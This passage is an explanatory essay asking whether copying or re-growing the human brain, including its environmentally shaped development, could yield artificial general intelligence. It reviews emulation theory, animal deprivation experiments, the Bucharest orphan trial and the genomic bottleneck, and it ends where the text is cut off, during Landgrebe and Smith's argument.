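# Is replicating the human brain's environmentally shaped processes a realistic route to artificial general intelligence?

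## The argument and what "replicating the brain" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. One proposed way to build it is to replicate the human brain, the only undisputed example of a physical system with such broad intelligence. A long-standing objection is that a human mind depends on more than the brain. It forms over many years, as a growing brain acts through a body in a physical world and among other people, and some critics conclude that nobody could reproduce such a mind in a machine. Others take the brain as proof that general intelligence is physically possible, but disagree about how closely an engineer would have to copy it.

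### Brains, neural networks and AGI

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a projection called an axon. An axon meets another cell at a junction called a synapse, where a signal from one neuron makes the other more or less likely to fire. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) puts the number of synaptic strengths in a human brain at 10^14 (a hundred trillion) or more. Activity and experience cause lasting changes in these connections, a process called plasticity, through which upbringing physically changes the brain.

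An artificial neural network is a mathematical model inspired by this arrangement. Each of its units is a simple formula that multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable "weights", adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets the weights. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes how this works for a large language model, a network that predicts text. The weights start out random. The network predicts the next word of a passage, a program compares the prediction with the actual word, and a method called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over text from across the internet. They usually then train the model with human feedback on its answers and with tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts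 it towards the ones that earn reward. Schons notes that, despite the shared vocabulary, these networks have very little in common with brain tissue.

Arguments about such systems often mention two abilities that people have from childhood, using a world model and learning continually. A world model is an internal model that a system uses to predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while in use, without forgetting what it learned before.

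The meaning of the term AGI has shifted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book whose definition leaves out the brain and refers instead to solving varied problems, including ones unknown to the system when it was built. Most recent definitions also leave out the brain. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list ten faculties, from perception to social cognition, and judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier set of principles that also judge systems by performance rather than process, and under which the ability to act physically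 increases a system's generality but is not required for it.

Researchers agree less about whether AGI needs a body. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the well-educated adult as its standard, leaving out motor skill and touch but including the ability to store new long-term memories. *Physical AI* (2026) sets the goal of a "physical AGI" that also acts reliably in the physical world. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard, arguing that human cognition is not truly general. If general intelligence includes cooking a meal in a stranger's kitchen, it requires some kind of body by definition, whereas a definition that covers only reading, writing and reasoning leaves the matter open. Public claims often skip the issue. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI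 had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test.

### Three premises and two conclusions

The case against replicating the brain has three premises, which its supporters and opponents often run together.

- Environment premise: long interaction with a body, a physical world and other people produces human general intelligence.
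- Complexity premise: this interaction, and the brain it produces, are too complex for anyone to reproduce in a machine.
- Necessity premise: a machine can become generally intelligent only by reproducing that interaction or its product.

Together, the environment and complexity premises support only the weak conclusion that replicating the brain is not a realistic route to AGI, not the strong conclusion that no route is realistic. Similarly, if no workshop could ever reproduce a living swift, copying swifts would be a poor way to build an aircraft, but aircraft would still be possible. To reach the strong conclusion, a critic also needs the necessity premise, and must support it with more than a description of how human minds happen to form.

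The environment premise makes the task larger, because without it an engineer might hope to read the plan of a mind from the genome. The complexity premise must cover both the interaction and its product, the finished brain, because the necessity premise allows a machine to reproduce either one. The argument therefore fails if engineers can either copy a finished brain by scanning it or give a machine a good enough upbringing, even if the other route is impossible. The reproduction need not be exact, since no two people share a life history or a wiring diagram, yet both can be generally intelligent. So the complexity premise must claim that even a rough reproduction, good enough to preserve ability, is infeasible.

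Few people in this debate think that replicating the brain is impossible in principle. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two of AI's harshest philosophical critics, both accepted that a brain simulation is possible in theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, comes close to the weak conclusion. He compared simulating a brain without a theory of intelligence to building an airliner by copying a bird feather by feather. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw the strong conclusion because they hold that nobody can model a system as complex as the human mind. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland also draws it, because computers do not grow up, belong to a culture or act in the world.

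However, accepting the environment premise does not require pessimism. In *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev accept both the environment premise and the necessity premise. They argue that a real thinking machine would have to develop through verbal and non-verbal interaction with people and the outside world. But they reject the complexity premise, and so treat their argument as a specification for a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom also reject the complexity premise, but they consider copying the finished brain instead, which they regard as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal.

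### Evolution, growth and culture

"Environment" covers processes on three timescales. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection in animals' surroundings shaped the genes that guide how a brain is built. Over centuries and millennia, people accumulate culture, including languages, number systems, tools and ways of teaching. This culture exists largely outside any one person's head, and each child takes in only part of it. Over a single lifetime, a child's own experience shapes that child's brain.

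A Soviet dispute that Efimov and colleagues recount shows how much can go wrong when people confuse these. In the "Zagorsk experiment", four deafblind pupils of a special boarding school went on to graduate in psychology from Moscow State University. All four had learned to speak before they lost their sight and hearing, and each still had a little sight or hearing left. Supporters of the teaching method nevertheless said that the four had been deafblind from birth, and took their success as proof that social factors alone form a mind, with no role for genes. Evolution and early growth had already produced much of what the supporters credited to culture.

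Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and became a noted author, is a better documented case, though its meaning is still disputed. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas used it to argue that language can make up for missing senses because it gives access to perceptions that a whole society has already processed. Efimov and colleagues answer that Keller's education relied on her remaining senses, especially touch, and that deafblind people use gestures before they learn words. Both points seem right, within limits. Keller's life is evidence against the idea that general intelligence requires one fixed set of experiences, but it does not suggest that a mind could form without any.

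The timescales matter because a learner can have the product of a process without going through it. A child does not repeat the evolution of the eye or reinvent writing. The same may be true of a machine, to an extent that depends on what "replicating" means.

### Emulation and simulation

Engineers distinguish two ways of reproducing a system. A simulation matches its outward behaviour. An emulation matches that behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of it, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom, who brought the distinction from computing into the study of brains, also state it formally. Let a system have an internal state x(t), which changes with its input I according to a rule f, and let another rule g turn the state into output:

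x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same output, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, a one-to-one relabelling of one system's states as the other's makes F the same rule as f.

Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for brains. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until copy and original diverge. But brains are noisy, and people think coherently despite this. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser test, under which a copy succeeds if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy would behave in a way that was possible for the original, though it might not match what the original would have done on a particular occasion.

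*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Large language models are simulations in this sense, and Schons calls them "widely successful" ones. By Schons's working definition, a biologically faithful emulation needs a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, varied cell types, detailed models of single neurons, interacting chemical signalling systems, timing to the millisecond, connections that grow and disappear as in life, and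 a virtual body. The last two requirements concern the environment, since the emulation needs a body to gain experience and changeable connections to keep being altered by it.

### Four things "replicating" can mean

In the most literal sense, replicating the brain means scanning one adult's brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Engineers would not need to recreate the person's environment, because its effects are already present in the pattern and strength of the brain's connections. They would not need a theory of intelligence either. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that they could work from a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, much as a technician can copy a program without knowing what it is for. They distinguish two levels of success: an individual emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills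 of the person scanned, and a species-generic emulation, which shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning capacity but does not reproduce any particular person. Since typical human behaviour includes talking, even the species-generic emulation must get the effects of an upbringing from some source.

A second meaning is repeating the development that forms a brain. Engineers would build something like a newborn's brain and let it grow up, as Alan Turing proposed in 1950 with a "child machine" that people would educate. They would also have to supply its environment, which means a body, a world to act in, and people willing to raise it. To describe what such a world would have to include, Efimov and colleagues borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the part of the world that a given creature can perceive. They sort a machine's possible surroundings by whether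 interaction is verbal or non-verbal and whether it is virtual or physical. By their definition, a machine has general intelligence only when it can pursue its goals in all four combinations. Turing's test, a typed conversation with a hidden partner, covers only the verbal, virtual combination.

Replicating the brain can also mean borrowing its principles, such as networks of simple units, learning from reward or separate memory systems, to build something that is not a brain. Such a machine still needs an environment, but not necessarily the human one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned partly by reinforcement in an environment that consisted of a board and its rules. Researchers disagree about how rich the environment must be for general ability. In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue that larger models alone will not produce AGI, which they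 think requires perception, embodiment and reasoning that connects with the physical world. Embodiment here means having a real or simulated body that senses and acts on its surroundings in a continuous loop. Part of their evidence is a list of things that language models did badly in early 2025, and that list quickly became dated.

The loosest meaning is matching human abilities by any method, which reproduces only the brain's results. Large language models are the leading example. Instead of growing up in an environment, they learn from text written almost entirely by people who did.

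Whether records can substitute for experience depends on what they are meant to recover. Sandberg and Bostrom give a reason why even a complete recording of someone's life would not be enough to reconstruct that person's brain. They cite an estimate that such a recording could hold less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed among 10^22 possible pairs of neurons, so the recording provides at most two bits per synapse. If the wiring were arbitrary, specifying which connections exist would alone take about 28 bits per synapse, some fourteen times the whole recording. Real wiring follows regularities, so the true requirement is lower, but the mismatch is still clear. It counts against recovering one particular brain from the outside, which is the diary problem again, but not against acquiring the ability to speak or prove theorems, because very many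 different internal arrangements could have those abilities and a training program needs to find only one.

The four meanings draw on the three timescales in different ways:

| Meaning of "replicating" | Products of evolution | Products of individual growth | Products of culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a grown brain | Come with the scan | Come with the scan | Come with the scan, so far as the person had absorbed them |
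| Repeating development | Engineers build them in | Form anew, in a body and a world | Teachers and carers pass them on |
| Borrowing principles | Engineers choose some of them | Training in some environment takes their place | Vary with the design |
| Matching abilities by any means | Design and computing power take their place | Training takes their place | Arrive as text, images and other records |

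The weak conclusion applies directly to copying the brain and to repeating its development. It applies less strongly to borrowing the brain's principles, since a designer can leave out whatever proves too complex, and it does not apply to matching the brain's abilities by any means. A critic who wants to rule out that last approach must rely on the necessity premise.

### Three test cases

A perfect copy of an adult's brain, running on a computer with no body attached, would contain everything the environment had done to that brain, including its language, its memories and its knowledge of how to ride a bicycle. Without input or output, though, the copy could neither show nor use any of it. It would need a connection to the present, which is far less to supply than a childhood. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that a working emulation needs one process that turns brain activity into speech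 or movement and another that turns light, sound and the body's chemical signals into brain activity. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the model would have to include some parts of the body, though not all of it. They distinguish an adequate body and setting, which let the emulation function, from convincing ones, which it could hardly tell from real life. They expect the adequate kind to pose no major bottleneck, though an emulated person might find it confining and might have to learn to use an unfamiliar body. In this case the environment premise is true but creates almost no obstacle, so the objection depends entirely on whether anyone could make the copy.

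An equally perfect copy of a newborn's brain, with no world around it, would not be generally intelligent and could not become so, because it would have a human capacity to learn but nothing to learn from. In this case, the environment matters as much as defenders of the environment premise say. The copy would need an upbringing, but the case doesn't show how closely that upbringing would have to resemble a human one.

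The last case needs no new environment. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a living person with a device that responds to every signal as the old cell did and changes with experience as the old cell would have. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. The roboticist Hans Moravec described a scenario of this kind in the 1980s. The person keeps the same body, memories, friends and daily routine throughout. If every device works, no replacement takes away the person's ability to talk, plan or learn, and the result is an artificial brain with general intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom think the procedure is too intricate to be how anyone first emulates a brain, so the case matters as a point of principle. Searle held that conscious experience would fade away during such a replacement. Whether or not he is right, AGI concerns only what a system can do, not whether it has experiences.

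As a claim about ability, the argument depends on whether each substitute "really works". It assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, a cell's workings affect the larger system only through their overall effect, which a simpler model can capture. They concede that if no such level exists, emulating a whole brain is infeasible. A critic who accepts that each substitute works has also accepted that a machine can have general intelligence. To reject that conclusion, the critic must show that no device could replace a living neuron as it changes over a lifetime.

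## How much of a human mind comes from experience

Nobody disputes that children learn an enormous amount from experience. Researchers disagree about how much structure a brain already has when learning begins, and which kinds of experience it needs to develop normally. They cannot deprive children of experience to find out, so the evidence comes from animals that grew up without some part of normal experience, children who spent their early years in institutions, and calculations of how much information a genome can hold.

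### How activity changes synapses

A synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it joins. In the best-studied case, the sending neuron releases the chemical glutamate, which acts on receptors in the receiving neuron. One type, the NMDA receptor, lets calcium in only if glutamate arrives while the receiving neuron is already active. A strong surge of calcium makes the cell add receptors at that synapse, so the same signal has a larger effect next time. A weak, prolonged inflow makes the cell remove them. Inputs that regularly help to fire a neuron therefore strengthen, while inputs that fire out of step with it weaken. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian plasticity, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Over days and weeks, activity also changes the wiring, as axons grow new branches and withdraw old ones.

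This activity need not come from the outside world. Before birth, waves of spontaneous firing sweep across the retina. Arcaro and Livingstone explain in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) that these waves refine maps that chemical gradients have already laid out. In these maps, neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The brain can therefore use its learning mechanisms to develop before it has seen anything.

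Developmental scientists also distinguish experience common to nearly all members of a species from experience particular to one life. Almost every sighted animal sees edges and contrasts, and almost every human infant hears speech. Genes can specify a circuit only roughly if such input will reliably complete it. This is called "experience-expectant" plasticity. "Experience-dependent" plasticity stores what differs between individuals, such as the words of Romanian or the layout of a village. The distinction matters for replicating a mind's development because many different environments could supply the common experience, while individual experience can vary as widely as human lives do.

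### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eyelid of young kittens, which let through some light but no shapes. Kittens that spent their first three months this way were blind in the closed eye after it reopened, and the fault appeared to lie in the visual cortex, according to Wiesel's Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (1981). *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) reports that about 84% of cells in the visual cortex normally respond to either eye. After the closure, over 98% of the cells that Hubel and Wiesel recorded did not respond to the deprived eye at all, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*.

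Closing both of a kitten's eyes did less damage than closing one, so lack of use could not explain the effect. More than half of the cells in kittens with both eyes closed still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that inputs from the two eyes compete for the same cells, and that an eye without clear images loses. In monkeys, nerve fibres carrying signals from the left and right eyes normally end in alternating bands of cortex, each about half a millimetre wide. Wiesel's group found that when one eye had been closed since infancy, the open eye's bands had widened and the closed eye's had shrunk to thin strips.

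The effect of closing an eye depended on the monkey's age. Monkeys were most vulnerable in their first six weeks, when twelve days of closure had much the same effect on the cells as months of it. Their vulnerability then declined, and it disappeared by the age of one and a half to two years. Early damage was also reversible. When the researchers opened the closed eye at three weeks and shut the other, nearly all the cells switched to the reopened eye, but the same procedure at one year had no effect. Wiesel and Hubel called such a span of early life a critical period. In humans it may last five to ten years, with the greatest vulnerability in the first year. This explains why children born with cataracts often still see poorly after surgery, whereas adults who develop cataracts see normally afterward.

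Later work has made the boundaries of the critical period less sharp. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, put its start in kittens near the beginning of the fourth week and its end around the third month. Mitchell and Maurer point out that the end date depended on a single cat, which might have recovered because it had spent a long time with both eyes open before the researchers examined it. Later studies, also with few animals, put the end somewhere between eight months and a year. Each property of a cell also seems to have its own critical period. In one experiment, kittens saw movement in only one direction through one eye, and then the experimenters switched both the eye and the direction. Most cells ended up responding to the eye that had been open last but to the direction seen first, because sensitivity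 to direction becomes fixed earlier than eye preference. Studies of adults with impaired sight suggest that some capacity for recovery may last for life.

These experiments are the clearest demonstration that a mammal's brain needs experience to work normally. But Hubel and Wiesel also found that cells' preference for lines at particular angles, and their ability to respond to both eyes, develop through innate mechanisms. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), a critical review of claims about plasticity, adds that cells in a normal cat differ only by degree in how strongly each eye drives them. On this reading, closing an eye mainly changed the balance between existing inputs and gave the cells no new function. The experience the kittens lacked is also extremely common, since any lit surroundings with visible shapes would have supplied it.

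### Moving and paying attention

The most famous experimental support for the idea that a mind needs a body to act with comes from a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism transmitted its movements to carry the other around, so both received roughly the same visual stimulation. The researchers then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a platform with an apparent drop on one side. The kittens that had walked distinguished the drop from the shallow side, but the kittens that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

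*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a more careful follow-up test by Held's group. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, so a general reluctance to move could not explain the failure. Similarly, human adults wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked about, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves.

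Other laboratories had difficulty repeating some of this work, particularly the kitten result. One team suspected that the passengers had paid less attention to their surroundings. It gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others start a motorised cart by lifting their heads. These kittens learned to judge depth without walking, while equally passive kittens with less to interest them did not. Attention might also explain the result with separate eyes, if each kitten looked around less when it was a passenger. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises the further possibility that the original passengers saw the drop perfectly well but had not yet learned to connect what they saw with commands to their legs.

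The carousel experiment is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It shows that an animal learns more when it is engaged with what it sees, and that practice links sight to movement, but not that perception requires an animal to move itself, let alone that general intelligence does.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

Studies of vision can test whether evolution builds in something as specific as a category. Adult monkeys and humans have areas of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other objects, and these areas are in nearly the same place in every individual. Because of this regularity, and because faces are important to social animals, many researchers thought the areas were innate.

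*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes three macaques raised by humans who always wore welders' masks around them. The carers played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered dummies. The monkeys could hear and smell other macaques but could not see them. By about 200 days of age, normally raised macaques had several distinct face areas, but brain scans of the three that had never seen a face found weak and inconsistent responses to faces or none. Their areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in roughly the usual places, and the hand areas were larger than normal, averaging 311 cubic millimetres against 202. Arcaro and Livingstone report that when the monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

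An earlier experiment conflicts with the findings of Arcaro's group. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six to 24 months. When first shown photographs, the monkeys preferred faces to other things and could tell one face from another. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, they discriminated well only among faces of the kind they had seen. The difference in methods may explain some of the conflict, since Sugita measured behaviour and Arcaro's group chiefly measured brain activity. But it cannot explain all of it, because Arcaro's group also tracked its monkeys' gaze and found no preference for faces.

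*Face processing in animal models*, a review of work on newborn animals, supports the idea of an innate but coarse face template that experience refines. Arcaro and Livingstone think face areas can develop from something less specific. Monkeys have an orderly map of the visual field at birth, and the part that represents the centre of vision responds best to small, curved features. Young monkeys usually look straight at faces, which are full of such features, so the face areas form in that part of the map. The question remains open because so few animals have been studied, but on either account face processing needs experience to develop fully.

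Brain areas for cultural inventions show the same process without the dispute, because evolution cannot have produced them. Writing is only a few thousand years old, yet literate people have an area that responds to text, in much the same place in each person, and people who cannot read lack it. When Arcaro and Livingstone trained young monkeys to tell human symbols apart, the monkeys also developed areas for the symbols in consistent positions. Adults who had played a great deal of Pokémon as children had regions selective for its characters. The cortex therefore has an innate layout, but culture and individual habit can determine much of what its areas respond to.

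### Children in institutions

None of these animal experiments measured anything close to general intelligence. The best evidence on how experience affects it comes from children who grew up in institutions with few carers and little individual attention. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review, finds that those adopted at older ages generally had lower IQs. But adoptive parents may choose healthier or livelier children first, in which case late adoption would be partly a result of low ability.

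The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children at random. In 2001 its researchers recruited 136 children from the city's six institutions for young children, excluding those with genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The children were six to 31 months old, and 22 months on average. The researchers drew names from a hat, sending 68 children to foster families the project had trained and leaving 68 in ordinary institutional care. They also recruited 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own families. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the project as the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster care and institutional groups did not differ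 significantly at the start in developmental scores, height, weight or head size.

By the age of four and a half, foster care had improved the children's cognitive scores, but not to the level of children who had never lived in an institution. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, which reviews these results, also describes adults in Britain who had been adopted from Romanian orphanages as children. Their unusual brain structure partly accounted for their lower IQs.

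Because the assignment was random, the gap between the two institutional groups is good evidence that a child's social surroundings affect intelligence. The gap probably understates the effect. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that the researchers let children in the institutional group move to families when places became available, and that many children in both groups changed homes over the years. The remaining gap between fostered children and those who had never been in an institution is harder to interpret, because that comparison was not randomized. Early deprivation may have done lasting harm, but the families who gave up their children may also have differed from other families in health or circumstances.

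Researchers have followed the participants into adulthood, though they have lost some along the way. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* reports that 89 of the 136 took a language test at about 18. The trial gives the environment premise randomised evidence about human thinking, which the animal work cannot provide. But it compared a poor human environment with a better one. Both contained bodies, objects, speech and other people, so the trial could not show what a mind would be like without any of them.

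### What animals can do without learning

Deprivation experiments test what goes wrong when experience is missing. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) describes what animals can do before they have had much time to learn. A foal can walk within hours of birth, spiders can hunt from birth, and a squirrel can leap from tree to tree within months. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine even if they have never met a fox. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

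The neuroscientist Anthony Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome, and that evolution did most of the learning, working on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. When he wrote, networks that recognised images learned from enormous numbers of labelled examples, in one case more than ten million question-and-answer pairs. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Many researchers concluded that children must have a far better learning method that needs no labels. Zador replies that even an excellent method could not explain what a newborn foal can do, because the foal has had almost no time to learn.

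Natural selection gives a reason to expect this. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and an otherwise equal rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will win because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage only where it eventually leads to better performance, typically because the surroundings change too fast or vary too much for genetic adaptation to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

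The inherited part is often a framework for learning. The hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, contains "place cells" that fire when an animal is at a particular location. Zador notes that these cells already form a map when young rats first explore an open space outside the nest. The tendency to make maps is innate, but the rat forms a new map for each new place. He suggests that inherited circuits similarly help infants learn language, though what people inherit for language is much more controversial than what mice inherit for digging.

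The evidence for innate behaviour is strong, but it is hard to extend to general intelligence. Most of Zador's examples are activities that survival has depended on for millions of generations, which is not true of algebra. Zador also calls humans an outlier that spends more time learning than perhaps any other animal. His argument still undermines the common comparison between a child and an untrained network, because training a network from random weights has to do what evolution has already done for the child, as well as what upbringing does.

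### The genomic bottleneck

However much evolution has learned, it can pass on only what fits in a genome. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters and so carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, giving a maximum of

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits,

or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador rounds this up to one gigabyte, about an hour of streaming video. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 10^3 synapses each, which makes 10^14 synapses. To say which of 10^11 neurons a given synapse connects to takes log₂ 10^11 ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections needs

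10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits.

That is about 600,000 times the genome's total capacity. A shorter list, which ignores the order of each neuron's connections, takes about 28 bits per synapse, which is still about 470,000 times what the genome could hold. Recording the strength of each connection would widen the gap. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

In small animals, the genome is large enough to specify every connection between neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table marking which of them connect to which needs only 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, as one would expect if genes could dictate each connection. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to hold rules for building one, which can be far shorter than such a list.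 For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, and real brains seem to reuse similar modules many times. Chemical markers on the surfaces of neurons can also determine which cells connect.

The shortfall does not measure how much information experience contributes. A repeated rule produces a lot of wiring without adding any information, and some details of growth are a matter of chance. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, even a complete recording of a life holds far too little information to fill the gap. Most of the list of connections must therefore consist of patterns that a shorter description could capture, or of random detail that no one needs to reproduce to get a working mind.

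### Compressing artificial networks

Artificial networks can help to test whether compact rules can produce useful abilities and not just regular patterns. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador and Alexei Koulakov, trained a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger one. They gave every unit in the large network a binary label, loosely comparable to the markers on a neuron. The small network took the labels of any two units and calculated the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced all the weights of the large network.

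The researchers trained the large network on its task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and then rebuilt the large network from the small one's output. They repeated this cycle up to 500 times, then tested the rebuilt network before any further training, much as one might test a newborn animal.

| Task | Weights and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Result with no further training | Result after ordinary full training |
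|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | about 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | about 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% correct | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3.3 million | 492-fold | almost the trained level | trained level |
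| Making a simulated cheetah run | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | trained level |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on either image task. On the digits, shuffling the generated weights lowered the large network's accuracy to chance, so the small network had encoded specific wiring and not just a sensible range of weights. In the game BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

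A head start did not make the networks learn faster. On the photographs, a compressed network performed better at first, then improved along the same curve as one that had started from random weights. Benefits for new tasks were mixed. Compressed knowledge of handwritten digits did not help with recognising clothes, and slightly slowed learning. Compressed knowledge of photographs helped with reading house numbers as much as the full set of weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. The compressed cheetah network also adapted more quickly when the researchers increased gravity by half. Ordinary training had often produced odd solutions, such as sliding on its back, that worked only under the original conditions.

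The experiments show that compact wiring rules can encode real abilities, but not that rules as compact as a human genome can encode a human infant's. Compression reached hundreds or a few thousand times on narrow tasks, far short of the several hundred thousand times the brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could scale because the minimum size of the small network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that minimum only ensures that every neuron can have a distinct label, not that the resulting network would perform well. The method also copies a trained network's weights into the "genome", which evolution cannot do because parents do not pass learned synapses to their children.

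### Why the bottleneck cuts both ways

The genome's limited capacity is partly good news for an engineer who hopes to repeat a brain's development. The genetic part of what evolution contributed to the wiring of a newborn's brain takes up less than a gigabyte. The number of connections in the brain therefore doesn't show that the innate starting point is too complex to reproduce, because nobody would have to specify them one by one.

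But a short description can be very hard to find and hard to use. In the 2024 experiments, the compact rules came from networks already trained on the task, and in nature they evolved over an immense number of lives. Reading the human genome does not reveal the rules, because they take effect through proteins, dividing cells and chemical gradients in an embryo. An engineer would have to simulate enough of that growth or work out simpler rules with the same result. Even a perfect set of starting rules would produce only an infant, which would still have to learn a language and arithmetic from other people.

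Zador also concludes that, because human abilities are so specialised, only a machine structured like a brain could match them. This is a version of the necessity premise, though it concerns design rather than upbringing. Part of his evidence was that the networks of 2019 fell far short of a four-year-old in language, reasoning and common sense. Large language models have since removed much of that support, at least for language and reasoning.

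### The form of the environment premise that survives

Newborn brains have maps, preferences and circuits that prepare them to learn some things quickly, so the environment premise is false if it means that experience forms a mind from a blank slate. It is also false if it means that a mind needs every feature of a normal human childhood to develop. A monkey raised without seeing faces still developed brain areas for hands and scenes, and the Bucharest children, despite their deprivation, developed minds that researchers could test with ordinary measures of thinking and language.

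A more modest version of the premise is well supported. Human general intelligence develops when a brain already organised by evolution receives certain broad kinds of experience, some of them within limited periods, and then acquires extensive knowledge and skill from a culture. The strength of the evidence varies across the premise's three parts. Experiments on vision firmly establish the need for input from the physical world. The Bucharest trial gives good evidence that other people matter to intelligence. The evidence that self-produced movement matters is the weakest, because attention may explain much of the carousel result.

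This version requires less of an engineer than a complete human childhood, but exactly how much less is unclear. An engineer could easily describe and supply patterned light, but not care. Foster families gave the Bucharest children more conversation, more play, steadier affection and probably many other things at once, and the trial could not separate their effects. Someone trying to raise a machine like a child would not yet know which of these to include.

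## Whether the brain is too complex to model

Showing that experience shapes the mind does not show that the result is impossible to reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith make the most detailed case for impossibility in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called this perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI, although he had reservations about its conclusion.

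### The steps of the argument

Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it handles the problems that arise in people's surroundings about as well as people do. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
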